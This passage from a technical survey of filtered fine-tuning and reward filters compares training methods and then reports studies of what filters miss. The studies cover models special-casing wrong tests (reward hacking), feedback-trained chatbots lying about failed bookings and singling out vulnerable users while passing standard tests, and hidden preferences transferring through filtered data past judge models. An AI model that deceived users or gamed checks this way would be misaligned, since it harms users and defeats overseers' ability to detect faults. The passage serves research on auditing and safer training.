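NFT matched DAPO on both models. On the smaller model, the plain filter was only 1.2 points behind GRPO, much like the filters with fresh samples in earlier comparisons, which used models of at most 7 billion parameters. The filter trailed NFT by 3.4 points on the smaller model and by 6.4 on the 32-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models already memorise well and have more to gain from their mistakes. However, size may not be the reason, because the larger model was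 a general one and the smaller one a maths specialist. Even on the larger model, the filter achieved 78% of NFT's improvement.

Entropy fell during training with the filter but rose with NFT and DAPO. Giving hard problems more weight also improved accuracy, and GRPO's weighting did no better than the simpler factor $1-p$.

### Weighting demonstrations by the failure rate

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) weights the supervised loss by that factor of $1-p$ alone. The model attempts each training problem twice, and a verifier marks the attempts. The model then trains by cross-entropy on an outside demonstration, weighted by the fraction of attempts that failed (1, 0.5 or 0). It never trains on its own attempts, which serve only to measure what it can already do.

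In a policy gradient with the pass rate $p$ as its baseline, $1-p$ is the advantage of a correct answer. The policy gradient also multiplies this advantage by $p$, the chance of finding a correct answer, so it vanishes on problems the model can't solve. A demonstration is always available, so Wen and colleagues replace this second factor with 1 and keep $1-p$. They acknowledge that the result is a substitute for the policy gradient and isn't mathematically equal to it.

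They trained small Qwen models on 10,000 multiple-choice maths questions with solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with accuracy on GPQA Diamond in brackets.

| Training | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 (14.1) | 56.4 (25.8) | 69.6 (10.1) |
| Cross-entropy | 24.2 (15.7) | 52.2 (17.2) | 76.4 (27.3) |
| Self-weighted | 24.2 (20.2) | 57.4 (26.3) | 79.0 (32.3) |
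| GRPO | 36.2 (26.8) | 59.4 (28.8) | 71.4 (30.3) |

The weights usually gave better results than plain cross-entropy, but for the 1.7-billion-parameter model they mainly prevented damage, since plain fine-tuning had made it worse than before training. GRPO did better on both tests with the two smaller models, despite having no demonstrations to learn from. It did worse on the largest model, but that run also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 9.6% to 5.6%, so the run was probably weak.

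A control run on the smallest model used random weights with the same average as the real ones. It scored 21.4% on MATH-500 and 15.2% on GPQA, compared with 24.0% and 20.7% for the real weights with four attempts per problem, so the benefit didn't come only from smaller updates. Eight attempts gave almost the same results as two. Two attempts are a crude measure, since a model that solves a problem half the time will pass both and skip the demonstration in a quarter of cases. On multiple-choice questions, it can also skip a demonstration after two lucky guesses.

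## What can a reward filter fail to catch?

Cross-entropy training teaches the model to reproduce every token of a kept output, but the reward usually depends on only part of it. A maths verifier compares only the final answer with the known one, so whatever reasoning led to a right answer goes into the training set too. The model can also pick up tone, coding style and habits that nobody thought to check.

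If we call any such feature a trait, Bayes' rule gives its frequency among the kept outputs:

$$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{kept}) = P(\text{trait}) \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{trait})}{P(\text{pass})}$$

Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user. If those answers pass the reward filter 60% of the time and the others pass 40% of the time, flattering answers make up about 14% of those that pass. If both pass equally often, the share stays at 10%. A filter removes a trait completely only if outputs with that trait always fail.

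### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer passes solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning, and the model then trains on that reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls such solutions false positives and gives the example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

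Mang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by PPO, rewarding only the final answer, and four annotators examined its solutions. The most common fault, in 34 of 131 cases, was an operation the model had not justified, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In 21 cases the model jumped to the right result, which they call a "Miracle Step". They suspect that the model had memorised these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of the other false positives.

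Stronger models make such mistakes too. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning, and gave them to four models from 2025. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are probably well above those for ordinary problems, because the researchers picked questions likely to produce false positives.

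Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions from older open models and found that false positives became more common as problems got harder. A drop in sound solutions can explain this. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by luck or memory 1% of the time on any problem. If it solves an easy problem soundly 80% of the time, about 1% of its right answers are false positives, but that share rises to a third on a hard problem it solves soundly only 2% of the time.

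Drawing more samples didn't close the gap between the accuracy measured by an answer check and the accuracy measured by people. False positives were also considerably more common when a problem counted as solved if any attempt reached the right answer than when a reward model chose the solution. A pass/fail filter is closer to the first case because it keeps every solution with a right answer, so ranking those solutions with a reward model might reduce false positives in the training data. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on false positives learns answers instead of methods, but they didn't train a model to test this.

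Reinforcement learning has the same weakness if it rewards only the final answer, as Mang's PPO model did. Mang and colleagues therefore replaced the answer check with a reward for the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria for each problem, and a small model scored each solution against them from 0 to 10. After PPO training with these scores, the model produced at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts on 62.6% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 26.7% for the model trained on final answers. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50. Gemini also judged whether the solutions were sound, though its judgments agreed well with those of human experts.

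Nobody in these studies tried the criteria as a filter for supervised training. They would probably help but still let some false positives through. False positives made up 98.2% of the solutions that scored 0 and 17.6% of those that scored a perfect 10.

### Outputs that the reward model overrates

A learned reward model gives some bad responses high scores, and best-of-K selection picks the response with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are worthless but exploit a flaw in the reward model that ranks them above all the others, and the reward model ranks the rest correctly. In the table, a response's true quality is its quantile among the ordinary responses, and an exploit counts as 0.

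| $K$ | Chance of selecting an exploit | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.82 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

As the number of samples $K$ grows, the reward model's score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at around 8 to 10 samples and then falls sharply. Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called reward-model overoptimisation, in 2023 for both best-of-N sampling and PPO. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), they compared scores from the reward model being optimised with those from a separate reference model, and plotted both against the KL divergence from the original policy. The gap between the two scores shows how far the policy has exploited the first model's errors.

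*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise reports that performance commonly rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, and most organisations train only one per domain because of the cost.

The decline isn't inevitable at practical sample sizes. In Wang and colleagues' maths experiments with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, human-judged accuracy generally kept rising with more samples. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. It also shows that such a model can be worse for policy-gradient training than a less accurate one. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while a policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are.

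Repeating the loop has much the same effect as raising $K$. If a model reproduces the best-of-8 distribution exactly each time, the share of exploits in the example grows from 1% to 8% after one round, 47% after two and 99% after three. Fresh samples don't fix this, because they help the filtered loss track a reward that is itself wrong. The new human ratings that Gulcehre and colleagues suggested for ReST would help, because people could give the exploits low ratings before they became common.

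### When users reward manipulation

New ratings don't help if raters approve of answers that harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or a hotel, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it.

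The main results, including all those below, come from an iterated form of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains on the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues used filtered fine-tuning, in a version close to ReST-EM, which trained only on the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, so leaving out the bad examples did not make the training safe. They switched to KTO because filtered fine-tuning converged more slowly and less reliably.

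The model started as a safety-trained Llama with 8 billion parameters that rarely behaved badly in most settings, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In theory, a modest advantage in ratings is enough to cause this. Suppose 5% of replies are harmful, and users approve of 60% of the harmful replies and 40% of the others. Each round of filtering then multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by 1.5. If the model fits the filtered replies exactly and users rate new replies each round, 75% of replies are harmful after ten rounds.

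This calculation applies to each prompt separately. The model can therefore learn to give a vulnerable user harmful replies, however many other users give sensible ratings, as long as it can tell the users apart. Williams and colleagues found that when only 2% of users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

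A second filter used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. It often reduced the harm, but none of its four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy and political settings, the veto caught most of the overt harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests, but it didn't reduce the harm much in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

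The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the settings are unrealistic. They cite a concurrent study in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can lead models to mislead paid human annotators about facts and code. Paid annotators are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them.

### Training a reward hacker with correct labels

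In all these cases the reward accepted something it should have rejected. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which the filter made no such mistakes and the unwanted behaviour still increased. Ariana Azarbal ran it with GPT-4o-mini on programming problems whose prompts included test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

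The experiment had four steps:

1. Sample solutions with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests even if it must special-case them. With this prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions per problem, select ones that aren't hacks, and remove any remaining hacks with a judge model and by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. Fine-tune the model on these examples, but with the system prompt removed.
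4. Test it on new problems of the same type.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A control model trained with the system prompt left in place hacked less than before. Filtering therefore worked as expected when sampling and training used the same prompt, and the increase in hacking depended on changing the prompt.

The filter had checked the code but not the model's reasoning, which was also in the examples. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test wrongly expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model considered "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" but then wrote a correct program.

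A model that fitted these examples exactly would never hack on the training problems, so the increase must come from how the training generalises. A reader of the post suggested that the model learned to reason about the tests, then kept its answers consistent with that reasoning. For example, a model that thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts, and hacks in half of those, has a hack rate of 5%. If training makes it think about the tests in 50% of its attempts but hack in only 30% of those, the hack rate triples to 15%.

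This also fits the results for other models. Training on the same examples without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o, but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a lot before training. In every model, it led to more hacking than training with the prompt left in. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would test the explanation more directly, and several readers asked for that experiment.

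The evidence for the effect comes from only a small dataset, in one type of task and a multiple-choice version of it. The post also says the effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. But engineers do change prompts between sampling and training, as STaR does when it deletes hints.

Azarbal later used the effect in reverse as a possible remedy, called recontextualization. The model generates outputs under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. This is meant to make the model keep behaving well even when the prompt would allow worse behaviour.

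### Traits hidden in number sequences

A reader can at least see suspicious reasoning, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues passed on a trait through data that contained no apparent trace of it. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered out every response that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, often named the teacher's favourite animal as its own.

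The formula at the start of this section explains why the filter couldn't prevent this. A format check passes number sequences from a teacher that loves cats as readily as those from any other teacher, so any slight preference for certain numbers survives filtering. Training then moves the student towards the teacher's distribution.

The effect is fragile in some conditions. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it for more animals, but only under particular settings. Transfer was strongest at intermediate values of the rank, which sets the size of LoRA's add-on matrices, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The system prompt also mattered. One student trained on a wolf lover's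 numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute that LoRA is the cause. Nief's comparison used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need higher rates. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with rank-1 matrices named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 sequences, training all the weights transferred the preference strongly too. Penalties that keep the student close to its original weights also strengthened transfer, although engineers often use them to prevent side effects.

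These findings matter for filtered fine-tuning when the sampler and the student are different versions of the same model. A model that trains on its own current outputs can't pick up a new trait from them. But for R1, STaR and ReST-EM, engineers trained the original model on outputs from a later version of it. A habit that the later version picked up in training could pass to the original through the filtered examples. None of these experiments tested such a pipeline, and most of the evidence concerns simple preferences that researchers deliberately gave the teacher. Still, R1's dataset had 800,000 examples, and Feng's results suggest that a large dataset makes transfer more likely.

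A stricter filter may not be enough. Feng and colleagues describe Draganov and colleagues' "phantom transfer" experiment, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. Rules and a judge model removed every answer that referred to the country. Although the judge was told what to look for and to flag even subtle signs, the preference still passed to the student. It could even pass to a student built on a different base model, probably because faint clues remained in the wording.

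Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer depends on a small set of tokens at which teachers with different traits would write different things. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removes the effect on number sequences. But to find these tokens, an engineer has to compare the teacher with others that have different traits, which is hard without some idea of what the hidden trait might be.

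### Is a fixed dataset easier to audit?

Filtered fine-tuning has an advantage over online reinforcement learning because the kept outputs are saved in a file before training starts. Engineers can read them, delete the bad ones, publish the rest and train again on the same data. They can also save the outputs of a reinforcement-learning run, but the model has usually trained on each batch before anyone could read it.

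In the perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal read many of the 146 examples and caught two or three hacks that the judge model had missed. Anyone who read the reasoning as well as the code could also have noticed how often the reasoning mentioned the tests.

Reading is much less practical for a large dataset. At one minute per example, R1's 800,000 examples would take one person more than six working years. A random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one example in 1,000. The reader would still have to recognise the fault, which nobody could do if it were a love of cats passed on through lists of numbers.

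A fixed dataset also allows automated searches for hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for the system prompt that makes a dataset most probable. As with fitting a filtered dataset, the average loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution that produced the data, so no prompt can achieve a lower average loss than the teacher's own prompt.

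The SALVE method first adjusts a set of artificial input vectors to fit the data. It then asks the model to state its system prompt with those vectors in place, and builds the answer one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Another approach, in which GPT-5.4 mini was given examples from the data and proposed prompts, never named the right animal. SALVE sometimes found the trait even in data that had not passed it on to a student. It was less reliable when researchers had altered the teacher's internal activations instead of its prompt.

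*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) uses a test that needs less compute and compares the wording of a dataset with that of clean answers. The test identifies the topic of the hidden preference with a correlation of 0.83 if the auditor knows which model was the teacher, and 0.46 otherwise. An engineer who filters a model's own outputs knows which model produced them, so the audit is easier than it would be for data from an unknown model.

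But the data alone don't determine what the student will learn. The same 25,800 sequences had almost no effect or a very strong one, depending on how Feng and colleagues trained the student. They recommend that audits account for the planned training method. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which found the same kind of transfer in models that process images, also recommends testing the student after training. These tests need to cover the right prompts, since standard tests missed a chatbot that manipulated only 2% of its users.

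The advantage also shrinks as filtered fine-tuning becomes more like reinforcement learning. Fresh samples improve accuracy, but each new batch needs its own audit. Engineers could check ReST-EM's three datasets in turn, but SuperHF samples new responses for every training step, so there is no time to read them.
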